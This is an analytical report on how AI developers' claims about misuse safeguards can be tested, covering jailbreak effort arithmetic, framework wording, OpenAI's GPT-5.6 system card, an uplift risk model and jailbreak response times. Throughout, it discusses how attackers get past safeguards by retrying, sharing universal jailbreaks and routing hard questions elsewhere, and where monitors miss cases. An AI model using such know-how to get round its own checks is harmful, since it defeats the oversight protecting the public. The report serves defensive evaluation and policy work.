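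A claim about how long an attack takes should specify whether the figure is an average or a minimum. Suppose that a skilled person needs 40 hours on average, and that discoveries again arrive at a constant rate. This person has a 31% chance of succeeding within 15 hours, so one quick success wouldn't refute a claim about the average. But if 100 equally skilled people work independently, the first success will come after an average of 24 minutes. It would then be badly wrong to claim that the safeguards will last 40 hours, even though each attacker still needs 40 hours on average.

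Developers also make claims about how much effort narrow jailbreaks take. According to OpenAI, serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model, and if each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the effort required of the attacker grows exponentially. If an attacker gets past the safeguards 90% of the time and needs 50 successful exchanges in a row, the chance of getting through all 50 is about 0.5%, which supports OpenAI's argument.

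However, the calculation assumes that a single refusal ends the attack. If the attacker can retry a failed step, 50 successes take an average of only 56 attempts. The attacker's effort therefore grows exponentially with the number of steps only if failure sets them back, for example through an account ban that destroys their progress. A developer that makes this argument should also say how soon it bans people and how easily they can return.

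Even a well-specified cost usually covers only the first discovery, since later attackers can copy a published method.

### Claims about residual risk

The "sufficiently minimize" standard in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* leads to claims of this form. They address how much danger remains, which is what a regulator most wants to know, but outsiders find them the hardest to check.

Other frameworks use different words for a similar judgment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compared frameworks from twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). All twelve promised safeguards on deployment, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. The table below gives the wording for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as METR recorded it in December 2025.

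| Developer | What the framework provides | Words the reader has to interpret |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No deployment until safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough | "sufficiently minimize" |
| Anthropic | A recommendation that developers argue convincingly that small groups of users won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe | "strong argument", "significantly" |
| Google DeepMind | Capability levels at which a model without safeguards may be dangerous | "heightened risk" |
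| Meta | An end to development if a model reaches the critical threshold and Meta can't reduce the risk | "uniquely enable" |
| xAI | Numerical thresholds and metrics for managing risk | "may utilize" |

xAI's framework looks the easiest to test because it relies heavily on numerical benchmarks, as METR notes. But xAI only says that it "may" use them, so a bad score wouldn't necessarily breach anything. Meta's test has a different difficulty. It asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the answer depends partly on what attackers could do with other companies' models.

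Anthropic's wording has become more cautious as its models have become more capable. Early versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next capability level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic still promised to reduce risk to "acceptable levels" if the required safeguards weren't ready. In the version that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation on chemical and biological weapons but says "we cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

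The newer sentence is more believable, given how often attackers succeed. It is also harder to breach, because a company can fail to meet an expectation without breaking a promise. Quotations from such a policy should include the version number, since Anthropic published five versions between February and July 2026.

OpenAI's framework doesn't define "sufficiently." Its system cards could, but they repeat the framework's phrase and state only that OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient.

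The acceptable level of risk may also depend on what competitors release. The Frontier Model Forum says that whether residual risk is acceptable depends partly on "the broader risk landscape". OpenAI's framework lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI announces the change and meets other conditions. In June, Anthropic said that its safeguards made the risks from Fable 5 "comparable to the risks of existing models already deployed across the industry".

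This relative claim is easier to test than "sufficiently minimize". A red teamer who gets past Fable 5's safeguards can give the same task to other public models and see whether they do it as well, which might take a few days. But a favourable result doesn't tell the reader how dangerous those other models are. Anthropic's policy addresses this by requiring its periodic Risk Reports to analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards.

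### Claims about detecting, fixing and reporting breaks

When someone reports a jailbreak for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it will reproduce the problem, fix it and test again. OpenAI also runs a round-the-clock response programme for Astra. Anthropic said its monitoring of Fable 5 was meant to "quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks", and it began keeping customer data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks.

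Outsiders can use a jailbreak to test a claim of this kind, though the jailbreak alone doesn't disprove it. A red teamer can report the method, wait, and try it again. If the developer has promised a fix within 72 hours, the red teamer can find out three days after the report whether it kept that promise. If the developer has only promised to act quickly, a jailbreak that still works a week later is only weak evidence that it broke the promise.

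Detection is harder to check from outside, because a developer can fix every jailbreak it knows about and still miss others. OpenAI found that its monitoring system for GPT-5.6 caught 94.8% of the high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of the cybersecurity cases in a deliberately difficult test set. The figures don't describe ordinary traffic, but a system that misses about one in five hard cyber cases can't support a promise to detect every break. A red teamer could disprove that promise by revealing a jailbreak that had worked unnoticed for weeks.

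Developers sometimes word their claims about fixes carefully. OpenAI says that all the problems private testers found in GPT-5.6 were "mitigated before launch", but says only that it "has worked to reproduce and mitigate" the UK AI Security Institute's jailbreaks, which leaves open whether those fixes succeeded. Even a successful fix for one method may leave similar methods working.

Promises to report also need deadlines. Anthropic commits to keeping its safeguards as its latest Risk Report describes them, or to tracking and reporting noteworthy departures, generally in a later Risk Report. Those reports appear every three to six months, so Anthropic could keep its promise even if outsiders learned of a lapse long after it had ended.

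### How OpenAI approved GPT-5.6 despite the breaks

The system card for GPT-5.6 combines most of these forms. OpenAI concludes that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm, and discloses in the same chapter that the UK AI Security Institute kept breaking them. The argument connecting these two statements makes them compatible.

OpenAI starts from three kinds of catastrophe: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a self-spreading exploit in widely used software, and a multibillion-dollar attack on international banks. It believes that existing attackers lack the skill, money or staff to carry these out. GPT-5.6 could find flaws and build parts of exploits, but in tests it couldn't complete attacks on hardened targets by itself. Attackers would therefore need its help through many steps, and they might be refused, blocked or banned at each one. OpenAI also argues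 that, for now, wide access helps defenders more than attackers.

The institute's results weaken one part of this argument. Some of its jailbreaks kept working throughout long tasks, so an attacker who had one wouldn't need a new jailbreak at every step. These are the jailbreaks that OpenAI says it concentrates on blocking. OpenAI's conclusion therefore has to depend more on the model's limited abilities, on account bans, and on fixing each jailbreak once it is found.

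The model's limits may be reassuring enough for the three catastrophes. But OpenAI also says it designed the safeguards to stop moderately skilled people from attacking large numbers of poorly defended targets, and the model's limits are much less reassuring there. In one of the institute's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 7 out of 10 attempts. The institute judged the model capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks once it had a way in, but noted that real networks are larger and more complex. Preventing these attacks therefore depends mostly on the safeguards, which the institute repeatedly broke.

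The card's opening summary makes a stronger claim than this evidence supports. OpenAI says it designed the system so that if an attacker completes one harmful step, the safeguards "will still stop the model from allowing severe harm". This prevention claim is in tension with OpenAI's later statement that some universal jailbreaks probably exist. The claim about residual risk would have been a better opening.

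OpenAI's conclusion could still be right. The company based it on a fuller internal report, which it withheld partly because the details might help attackers. Universal jailbreaks in every round evidently weren't enough to make OpenAI delay the launch. A public reader can't tell what finding would have been enough, or whether the institute's findings changed OpenAI's estimate of the risk.

### Whether careful wording makes a claim impossible to disprove

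According to critics, as developers learn which claims attackers can refute, they may retreat to claims that nobody can refute. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a blog post on the 2025 revision, calls the standard for high-capability models "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the fundamental design principle of Anthropic's new policy. The public learns nothing from a company's claim to have met its standard if no possible event could show that it had failed.

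The objection is right about "sufficiently minimize" as OpenAI uses it, but it doesn't apply to every cautious claim. A developer can admit that its safeguards will sometimes fail and still name the events that would prove its judgment wrong. For example, it could say that it considers the risk acceptable as long as nobody with an ordinary account can use the model to complete a specified kind of attack for less than a stated cost, and that if someone does, it will restrict the model until it has reassessed the risk. A jailbreak would refute this claim only if it let someone with an ordinary account complete such an attack below that cost, so red teamers would know what to attempt.

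SecureBio's report on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how precise such wording can be. It gives the dates of access, the versions tested, the safeguards switched on in each, and the benchmark used, so someone with the same access could repeat the test and contradict the result. SecureBio had an easier task than a developer does, because it was describing a finished test, while a developer has to make a promise about the future.

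Even when a safety case names its failure conditions, somebody still has to decide whether they have occurred. After a researcher published what appeared to be forbidden answers from Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some hadn't come from the model and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources, as Kovacs reported in *SecurityWeek*. Anthropic may well have been correct, but it was judging evidence against its own product, and readers had no agreed definition of a harmful answer with which to check its judgment. A developer can reduce this problem by publishing its definition before launch and asking an outside body to settle disputes.

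A developer could also choose conditions that are too lenient or that only it can observe. Leniency is the less serious fault, because anyone who can read the condition can argue that it should be stricter. Outsiders cannot check whether a condition that depends on private data has been met, so a person with an ordinary account should be able to test at least some of the conditions.

Anthropic reasonably argues that AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous, or which safeguards will then be needed. This is a good reason to keep a framework general, since it has to cover models that nobody has built, but a much weaker reason to keep a system card general. By the time a developer writes the card, the model exists, testers have attacked it for weeks, and executives have decided that the remaining risk is acceptable. The executives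 must have had some idea of what would have changed their minds, and the developer can publish it.

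## Setting the risk threshold and estimating risk from red-team effort

OpenAI didn't say how much risk would have stopped it from releasing GPT-5.6. To specify this, a developer needs a risk threshold, the level of residual risk above which it won't deploy a model or will restrict it. It also needs a way to estimate whether a model exceeds that threshold. Red-team results aren't enough by themselves, because they measure hours of effort, while a threshold is expressed in deaths or money.

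In 2025, Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research and five colleagues, three of them at the UK AI Security Institute, published a method for estimating risk from red-team effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* follows an imaginary developer trying to show that the safeguards on its dangerous model keep the risk low. Safeguards slow attackers down, and many attackers will give up before they succeed. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes this method as one possible way to use test results in deployment decisions, which other developers may need to adapt.

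### Measuring the time that safeguards cost

The attacker in the example is a novice with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it. The developer uses refusal training, classifiers on both requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, and a bounty for reported jailbreaks, and it releases fixes every 24 hours.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that covers each stage of the path to harm, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would need. The staff who build the safeguards never see the set, so they can't tune the safeguards to those particular requests. If the real requests are too dangerous to show to a red team, the developer can substitute safer ones, but must then demonstrate that its safeguards are equally strict with both kinds.

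The red team, made up of hired specialists and members of the public in a bug bounty, then tries to get the model to answer the requests. Its members earn more the more they extract. They may reword requests, split them up, take them in any order, and search the internet for jailbreaks or buy them. They should not own shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer the launch to go ahead. A grader scores each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as the model would be without safeguards).

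This produces a curve for each red-teamer that relates the number of requests fulfilled to the time spent evading safeguards. The curve climbs slowly and steadily if the red-teamer needs a new narrow jailbreak for every request. If they find a universal jailbreak, it stays flat for a long time and then jumps.

Account bans would interrupt the red team's work, so the developer tests them separately. In the main test, the developer leaves the accounts open, tells red-teamers when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty for each would-be ban. A second red team sets the penalty by measuring how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the team can't try. If a new account takes two days to obtain and an attack would lead to ten bans, the developer adds 20 days to the time that attack took.

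Finally, the developer combines the adjusted curves and extrapolates the trend to estimate how much time an attacker would lose to the safeguards for any given number of requests.

### The uplift model

Whether that loss of time matters depends on how long attackers are willing to work and how much the model would otherwise help them. Clymer and colleagues combine these in an "uplift model", where uplift means the extra harm attackers can do with the AI model compared with doing without it. In slightly simplified notation, the inputs are:

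| Symbol | Meaning | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | Expected number of attempts a year | Experts on the threat |
| *D* | Expected damage from one successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| *f*(*t*) | Probability density of the time *t* that an attacker invests before stopping | Experts on the threat |
| *N*(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with no AI assistant | Experts on the threat |
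| *M*(*t*) | Chance of success after time *t* with the unguarded model | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| *Q* | Requests an attacker makes per month with the unguarded model | Experts, using tests of the model's capabilities |
| *E*(*r*) | Total time needed to evade the safeguards for *r* requests | The red-team tests |

The model uses these to calculate *G*(*t*), the chance of success after time *t* with the guarded model, and then *R*, the expected harm per year:

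- Extra harm = *R*(guarded) − *R*(no AI)
- *R*(no AI) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *N*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*
- *R*(guarded) = *a* × *D* × ∫ *G*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*
- *G*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *M*(*r*/*Q*)

Each integral runs from zero to infinity and gives the average chance of success across attackers with different amounts of patience. Expected harm is this average multiplied by the number of attempts and the damage per success.

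In the last equation, the safeguards postpone each of an attacker's chances of success without removing it. An attacker who makes 60 requests a month would need three months to make 180 requests to an unguarded model. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes another three months, the attacker reaches the same point after six. This assumes that a jailbroken answer is as good as an unrestricted one, which is a reasonable approximation because jailbroken Claude models showed only a small loss of capability.

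The original paper's second equation contains an error. It uses the unguarded model's curve, *M*(*t*) in the notation above, where the paper's own definitions require *N*(*t*), the curve for a world with no AI assistant. As printed, the equation subtracts the harm from an unguarded model, which would make almost any safeguard seem to leave the world safer than having no model at all. The paper also uses the letter T for both the risk threshold and the time attackers invest.

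### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that attackers make 10 attempts a year and each success causes 1,000 units of harm. Half of the attackers quit after one month and half after six. Without AI, the first group never succeeds and the second succeeds 1% of the time. With a model that has no safeguards, an attacker's chance of success is 2% after one month, 5% after three and 10% after six. The developer finds in tests that evading the safeguards takes three months, and it sets its threshold at 300 units of extra harm a year.

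Without AI, the five patient attackers cause an expected 5 × 1% × 1,000 = 50 units a year. With the unguarded model they cause 500, and the five impatient attackers add 100.

With safeguards, the impatient attackers quit before they get anything useful. The patient ones lose three of their six months, so their success rate is 5%, the same as if they had three months with an unguarded model.

| World | Success after one month | Success after six months | Expected harm per year | Extra harm |
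|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0% | 1% | 50 | – |
| Unguarded model | 2% | 10% | 600 | 550 |
| Guarded model | 0% | 5% | 250 | 200 |

The developer shouldn't release the unguarded model, which is well over the threshold of 300, but it can release the guarded one, which is estimated at 200. That estimate already includes attackers who get past the safeguards and succeed, so the developer can admit that the safeguards will sometimes fail.

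The equation for the guarded model needs a correction, because it can give attackers a lower chance of success than they would have without AI. If the safeguards delayed the patient attackers by 5.8 months, those attackers would have only 0.2 months of useful help, and the equation would give them about a 0.4% chance of success. But they could ignore the model and have a 1% chance. The developer should therefore use whichever is higher, *N*(*t*) or the equation's result. Some attackers might waste months on failed jailbreaks and do worse than they would have without AI, but a safety case shouldn't count on that.

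The example also shows that the estimate depends heavily on the three-month delay. Assuming the chance of success changes linearly between the stated points, extra harm reaches 300 when the delay falls to 1.8 months. If the delay falls to a week, extra harm is about 500, almost as much as with no safeguards, because an attacker with six months to work loses little of that time.

That is worrying when expert testers often find universal jailbreaks within hours. A novice would be slower, but probably not three months slower if someone has published a working method. Safeguards like these can delay an attacker by months only if the attacker keeps losing access. Suppose a novice takes a week to find each jailbreak, the developer closes it the same day, and the project needs 13 separate sessions with the model. The safeguards then delay the novice by about three months. The delay that the developer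 measures therefore depends partly on how quickly it fixes jailbreaks.

### The claim tree

The estimate becomes a safety case once the developer states what has to be true for it to hold. Clymer and colleagues arrange these statements as a tree, with the main claim, C0, at the top:

| Claim | Content | Main evidence in the example |
|---|---|---|
| C0 | The assistant doesn't raise a given class of risk above the threshold | C1, C2 and C3 together |
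| C1 | It could do so only by helping novices along one identified path to harm | Experts' reading of capability tests |
| C2 | With safeguards in place and procedures followed, risk along that path stays below the threshold | The red-team tests, the uplift model and a commitment to respond |
| C3 | The safeguards will stay in place and remain effective | The developer's procedures, and the lack of outsiders able to remove the safeguards |

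Most of the argument rests on C2, which makes three claims: that the developer will correct the deployment within a month of seeing risk rise towards the threshold, that its tests put a cautious upper limit on risk a month ahead, and that this limit is currently below the threshold. The second claim depends on smaller ones, for instance that the red-teamers are more skilled than the novices they stand in for, and that the model behaves in tests as it does in use.

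The tree makes it easier to see which claim bad news affects. A published jailbreak affects C2, because it reduces the time attackers lose. It doesn't refute C0 unless the new risk estimate exceeds the threshold, or would exceed it before the developer could act.

C1 is easy to neglect because the red team never tests it. If attackers take a path the developer hasn't studied, an accurate estimate can still miss the danger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse in seven areas, from scams to biology. According to the American broadcaster WDBO, the people involved included spyware vendors and state-sponsored propagandists. A safety case that considers only novices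 with $30,000 doesn't cover attackers such as spyware vendors.

Anthropic's experience suggests that C3 is more than a formality. In August 2026 the company disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. A claim like C3 would have been false for that traffic for eleven months, though the added risk may have been small, because contractors are probably much less likely than the general public to include someone planning an attack. The evidence in the example safety case wouldn't have revealed this gap, because it covers whether outsiders could remove the safeguards and otherwise relies on the developer to follow its own procedures. A developer claiming C3 should also measure what share of its traffic passes through each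 safeguard.

### Where the model's assumptions fail

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of the uplift model's six assumptions are false, but argue that a developer can make all of them conservative. This is easier for slow projects, such as building a biological weapon, than for cyberattacks.

The risk model assumes that nobody succeeds in less than two weeks. A novice assembling a weapon may well need longer, but GPT-6 Astra produced a working exploit for a hardened operating system in under 12 hours in OpenAI's tests. Clymer and colleagues say that their case is hard to make where a few requests can do great harm, and they leave fast-moving threats as an open problem. A developer that applied the risk model to a fast-moving threat would leave the most dangerous attacks out of the total.

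The model also assumes that attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain little from more. The imaginary developer relies on this when testing its fixes, updating the safeguards after every three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first, because its experts believe a novice can't use more than three answers a day. Someone running an automated cyberattack could use hundreds. If a jailbreak works for a day before the developer fixes it, that attacker may finish the attack within the day, and the test would not have detected that risk.

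The risk model also assumes that the number of attempts is fixed and spread evenly over the year, and that the assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attacker needs. But an assistant might persuade people to try who otherwise wouldn't have, or let them attack richer victims. In the worked example, extra harm would reach 300 if the guarded model raised the number of attempts from 10 to 14 a year, or if it raised the damage per success by 40%. A 20% rise in both would bring extra harm to 310.

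*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a later model, addresses this directly by estimating four quantities for each type of attack: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that every step succeeds, and the damage. It then distinguishes between harm that AI adds through a higher chance of success, more attacks, and larger or better-defended targets. For ransomware, where a criminal can attack many small firms at once, this seems a better starting point than a fixed number of attempts. But it needs more estimates, and the developer would still have to add the red team's evidence on how far the safeguards reduce each one.

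The assumption that attempts are independent matters less for the arithmetic than it might seem, because expected harm is the sum of what each attacker is expected to cause, even if their successes tend to come together. But attackers share jailbreaks, so one person's discovery can reduce everyone's delay at once. Letting the red team search for and buy jailbreaks accounts for some of this sharing, provided that testing continues after launch. An average also doesn't show how much worse some years could be than others. In the example, expected harm of 250 units corresponds to an average of one success every four years, but a widely shared jailbreak could produce several in the same month.

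Finally, the risk model assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. Real attackers can ask the guarded model only the easy questions and take the hard ones to a library, a search engine or another company's model, so they may lose less time than the risk model predicts. Letting the red team choose its own order accounts for some of this, but the developer should also check which requests the red team left unanswered and whether an attacker could get those answers elsewhere.

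### Estimating the chances of success

Even if all six assumptions held, someone would still have to supply the numbers for the risk estimate. The example safety case lists only expert judgment as evidence that the harmful requests are representative and that the uplift model's assumptions and inputs are cautious. Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters".

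Small errors compound because the guarded model's 200 units of extra harm come from multiplying attempts, damage, the share of patient attackers and the increase in their chance of success. If the true values of the first three are each 20% higher than the experts thought, extra harm is about 346 units, which is over the threshold. A developer can guard against this by choosing pessimistic values, but Clymer and colleagues warn that excessive caution leads to false alarms and unnecessary burdens. Publishing a range and saying which value the decision used would be better.

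The model subtracts the chance of success without AI, so an error in that figure changes the estimate of extra harm. In the worked example, patient attackers succeed 1% of the time without AI. If the true figure were 3%, the guarded model's extra harm would be 100, and if it were zero, 250. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) found that red-team reports rarely measure what a motivated person could do with ordinary tools such as web search. The exercises usually end when harmful content appears, so they also don't show whether anyone could have used it.

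A human uplift trial fills part of this gap by comparing how well one group does with access to the model and another does without it. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the results depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get, and people often rely on a trial without understanding when its assumptions no longer hold.

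A trial would also need roughly 280 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 1% and 5% at the usual 5% significance level. In the worked example, each person would have to work for six months. A trial can use shorter tasks with higher success rates, but the developer then has to argue that the results carry over to the whole attack.

This makes it risky to treat an insignificant result as a sign of safety. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reviewed what developers' safety frameworks require of uplift studies for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The frameworks largely require non-expert participants, help that leads to reliable production and use of a weapon, and expert-level instruction whose effect is both statistically significant and large enough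 to matter. A small trial could easily miss a fivefold increase in the success rate when success is rare. A developer should therefore report the largest uplift that its trial can't rule out, and use that figure in the model.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), another successor to the 2025 model, proposes handling uncertain inputs more explicitly with Bayesian networks, which link uncertain quantities so that evidence about one changes the estimates of the others. A developer that learned of a new jailbreak could revise its estimate of the attackers' delay and see how the estimate of harm changed. The initial estimates would still come largely from experts, but readers could see how much each one affects the result.

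### Three ways to set the threshold

The 300-unit threshold in the example limits the increase in harm over a world without the model. A developer could instead limit the total expected harm, or the increase over the harm people can already do with other companies' models. The same safeguards can satisfy one of these limits but not another.

| What the threshold limits | Result for the guarded model | Who uses it |
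|---|---|---|
| Total expected harm (absolute risk) | 250 | OpenAI's main standard, in words; Anthropic's Risk Reports, in words |
| Increase over a world without the model | 200 | Clymer and colleagues; Anthropic for novel chemical and biological weapons, with the best AI of 2023 as the baseline |
| Increase over models already available | Depends on rivals | Meta and Microsoft; OpenAI and Anthropic under stated conditions |

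An absolute limit states how much harm to expect, which is what the public is most likely to ask about. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard is an absolute limit without a number. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) also rates risk in words, calling the risk of AI helping people make known chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". Anthropic defines absolute risk more broadly than the example does, as the risk there would be if every AI developer had models and practices like its own. The company's August report contains a formal model of the risk of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues harmful goals of its own. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* notes that the August report treats chemical and biological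 weapons less formally.

An absolute limit works poorly where the harm is already common. Criminals carry out damaging cyberattacks every day without AI, so total harm might exceed any sensible limit before the developer released anything. For such risks, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends limiting the increase in harm from AI, and stating that limit as an amount instead of a percentage. A 5% increase in heart attack deaths would mean far more deaths than a 5% increase in shark attack deaths.

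Clymer and colleagues use this form, but "a world without the model" is ambiguous. It could mean a world with no AI assistants or the present world without that one product. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean and recommends that they specify it. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is clearer than most because its baseline is what a team could do with the best models of 2023, which doesn't change when someone releases a new model.

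*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published frameworks refer in some form to comparison with models already available. Meta's "uniquely enable" test is one example. Microsoft considers what its model adds to existing tools, including models whose weights anyone can download. Google DeepMind may relax its protection against theft if public models with weaker security can do the same things. Amazon compares its models with other "existing tools", which may or may not include AI.

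OpenAI and Anthropic put more conditions on using the comparison. Under OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company could weaken safeguards after a rival's release only if it announced the change, confirmed that the risk had really changed, judged that overall risk wouldn't rise meaningfully, and kept its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic requires additional analysis if the risk from the whole industry is high and a comparison with competitors helps to justify going ahead. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, its Board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company's mission, must both approve the report.

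### How comparison with rivals lets risk rise

Suppose several developers release models one after another, each more useful to attackers than the last. Each release raises expected harm by 200 units a year, and all the developers use the same threshold of 300.

| Releases so far | Expected harm per year | Increase over a world without AI | Increase over models already available |
|---|---|---|---|
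| None | 50 | – | – |
| One | 250 | 200 | 200 |
| Two | 450 | 400 | 200 |
| Three | 650 | 600 | 200 |
| Four | 850 | 800 | 200 |

The second release exceeds the threshold when compared with a world without AI, so its developer has to improve the safeguards or hold the model back. If releases are instead compared with models already available, every one passes, although harm after the fourth is 17 times its original level. Williams and colleagues call this gradual increase a "boiling frog" effect. They also describe a faster "race to the bottom", in which one careless release leads several competitors to weaken their safeguards at once.

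Developers can also pass a marginal-risk test more easily by dividing a large advance into small ones. The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* makes this point and adds that if ten companies each raise risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* likewise warns that comparing new models with earlier AI can make intolerable risks seem normal.

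There is a serious counterargument. Suppose a rival has already released an equally capable model with no safeguards, so expected harm is 600 whatever anyone else does. Attackers can then use the rival's model, and a second developer's safeguards mainly inconvenience its own honest customers. Anthropic gives a related reason for no longer promising to keep its own absolute risk acceptable regardless of what other companies do. It argues that if careful developers pause while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and those that paused can no longer do useful safety research.

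For misuse, this argument holds only if attackers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt that these conditions will always hold. If two of the ten attackers in the example hadn't heard of the rival's unguarded model, expected harm would be 490. A second unguarded release, from a better-known company, would raise it to 600, adding 110 when the company might have expected to add nothing. The company might also misjudge the rival's safeguards, since developers rarely know how well each other's safeguards work.

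The comparison is therefore useful evidence about what a release adds, but a poor threshold by itself. A developer that relies on it should also publish the increase over a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2023, and set a limit on that increase. If a rival's release has already pushed the increase past the limit, the developer may still decide that its own model changes little, but readers will be able to see that it is releasing the model in a situation it considers too dangerous.

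### Choosing the number

None of these methods determines whether the limit should be 300 units or 30. In its 2025 report on its stronger protections, Anthropic said it was difficult to identify a precise target for its safeguards, partly because it was still uncertain whether AI would help people make weapons at all. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) nevertheless urged the company to replace its qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. Similarly, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Microsoft promises in its framework to reduce risk to an acceptable level but offers no risk modelling to show that its safeguards would do so.

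As a starting point, Clymer and colleagues suggest that a developer aim to make a guarded model about as risky as a weaker model it would release without these safeguards. If it estimates that the weaker model causes 300 units of extra harm a year, it can use that as the threshold for the stronger one. This at least makes its decisions consistent and gives critics a specific judgment to dispute. But if the developer was wrong to accept the weaker model's risk, it will repeat the mistake. It should also keep the same weaker model as its reference, because resetting the threshold after every release would let the limit drift upwards, just as it does when a developer compares itself with rivals.

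A threshold also gives developers no reason to reduce risk further once they meet it. British safety regulation addresses this with the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* recommends considering for AI. Under this principle, a company keeps reducing risk until the next measure would cost far more than it is worth. The principle can't replace the threshold, because a risk might be as low as reasonably practicable and still too high to accept, but the two work well together. A developer with an estimate of 200 against a limit of 300 could release its model, but would still have to adopt an affordable measure that cut the estimate to 150.

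## Promising a response time for broken safeguards

The guarded model in the worked example stays below its threshold only while its safeguards work. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, extra harm starts to rise from 200 units a year towards the unguarded model's 550. How far it rises depends on the exposure window, the time from when attackers can use the jailbreak until the developer fixes it. Developers try to shorten this window through rapid response, which is finding a new jailbreak, fixing it and retesting while the model stays in use. A claim about residual risk therefore needs a promised response time to support it, and the developer can calculate how short that time has to be.

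### The steps of a response

Exposure often begins before the developer knows about the problem. The Next Web describes a spring 2026 case involving a flaw in access controls, not a jailbreak. A few contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers found a way to use models outside their assigned work. The flaw stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it exposed Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking biological answers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. That would have met a promise to respond within two hours, even though the exposure had lasted for weeks.

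Once a report arrives, the developer has to reproduce the jailbreak on the system that customers use, as OpenAI says it does for GPT-5.6. Staff need the exact prompts and the model version, so a screenshot is rarely enough. They should also run the method many times, because a model's answers vary and a method may work once in fifty attempts or every time. They need the success rate from before the fix to measure how much the fix lowers it.

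The developer then grades the jailbreak to decide how urgent it is. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said its timetable would depend on how widely known the jailbreak was, how well it worked, how many requests it worked on, what a fix would cost, and how much the fix would disrupt ordinary users. For the most severe cyber jailbreaks, such as those that criminals are using to devastate power grids or banks, Anthropic now promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it has confirmed the severity, but it does not promise when it will finish.

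After the fix, the developer repeats the original attack. If it fails every time, as OpenAI's best automated attack on GPT-5.6 eventually did, the developer knows only that this method no longer works, so testers also need to try variants. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* suggests making several edited copies of each jailbreak and giving them to different members of the red team, to see how much each person can extract before the next update. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bug bounty before deploying significant changes to its classifiers. A bounty gives better evidence, but the old weakness may stay open until the new version is deployed.

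Finally, the developer checks how many harmless requests the new version blocks. When Anthropic retrained a classifier on new jailbreaks in a 2025 test, its false alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. The retrained Fable 5 classifier also blocked more ordinary coding requests. One such increase may be tolerable, but if every fix added the same 3.6 percentage points, the classifier would block about 90% of those biology questions after 20 fixes. Anthropic expects that training on more examples of harmless biology would offset the increase.

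### How long each kind of fix takes

The quickest fix is probably to widen what a classifier blocks. A classifier typically scores each exchange, and the developer can lower the blocking threshold without retraining anything. This also immediately blocks more harmless users' exchanges, so it works best as a stopgap.

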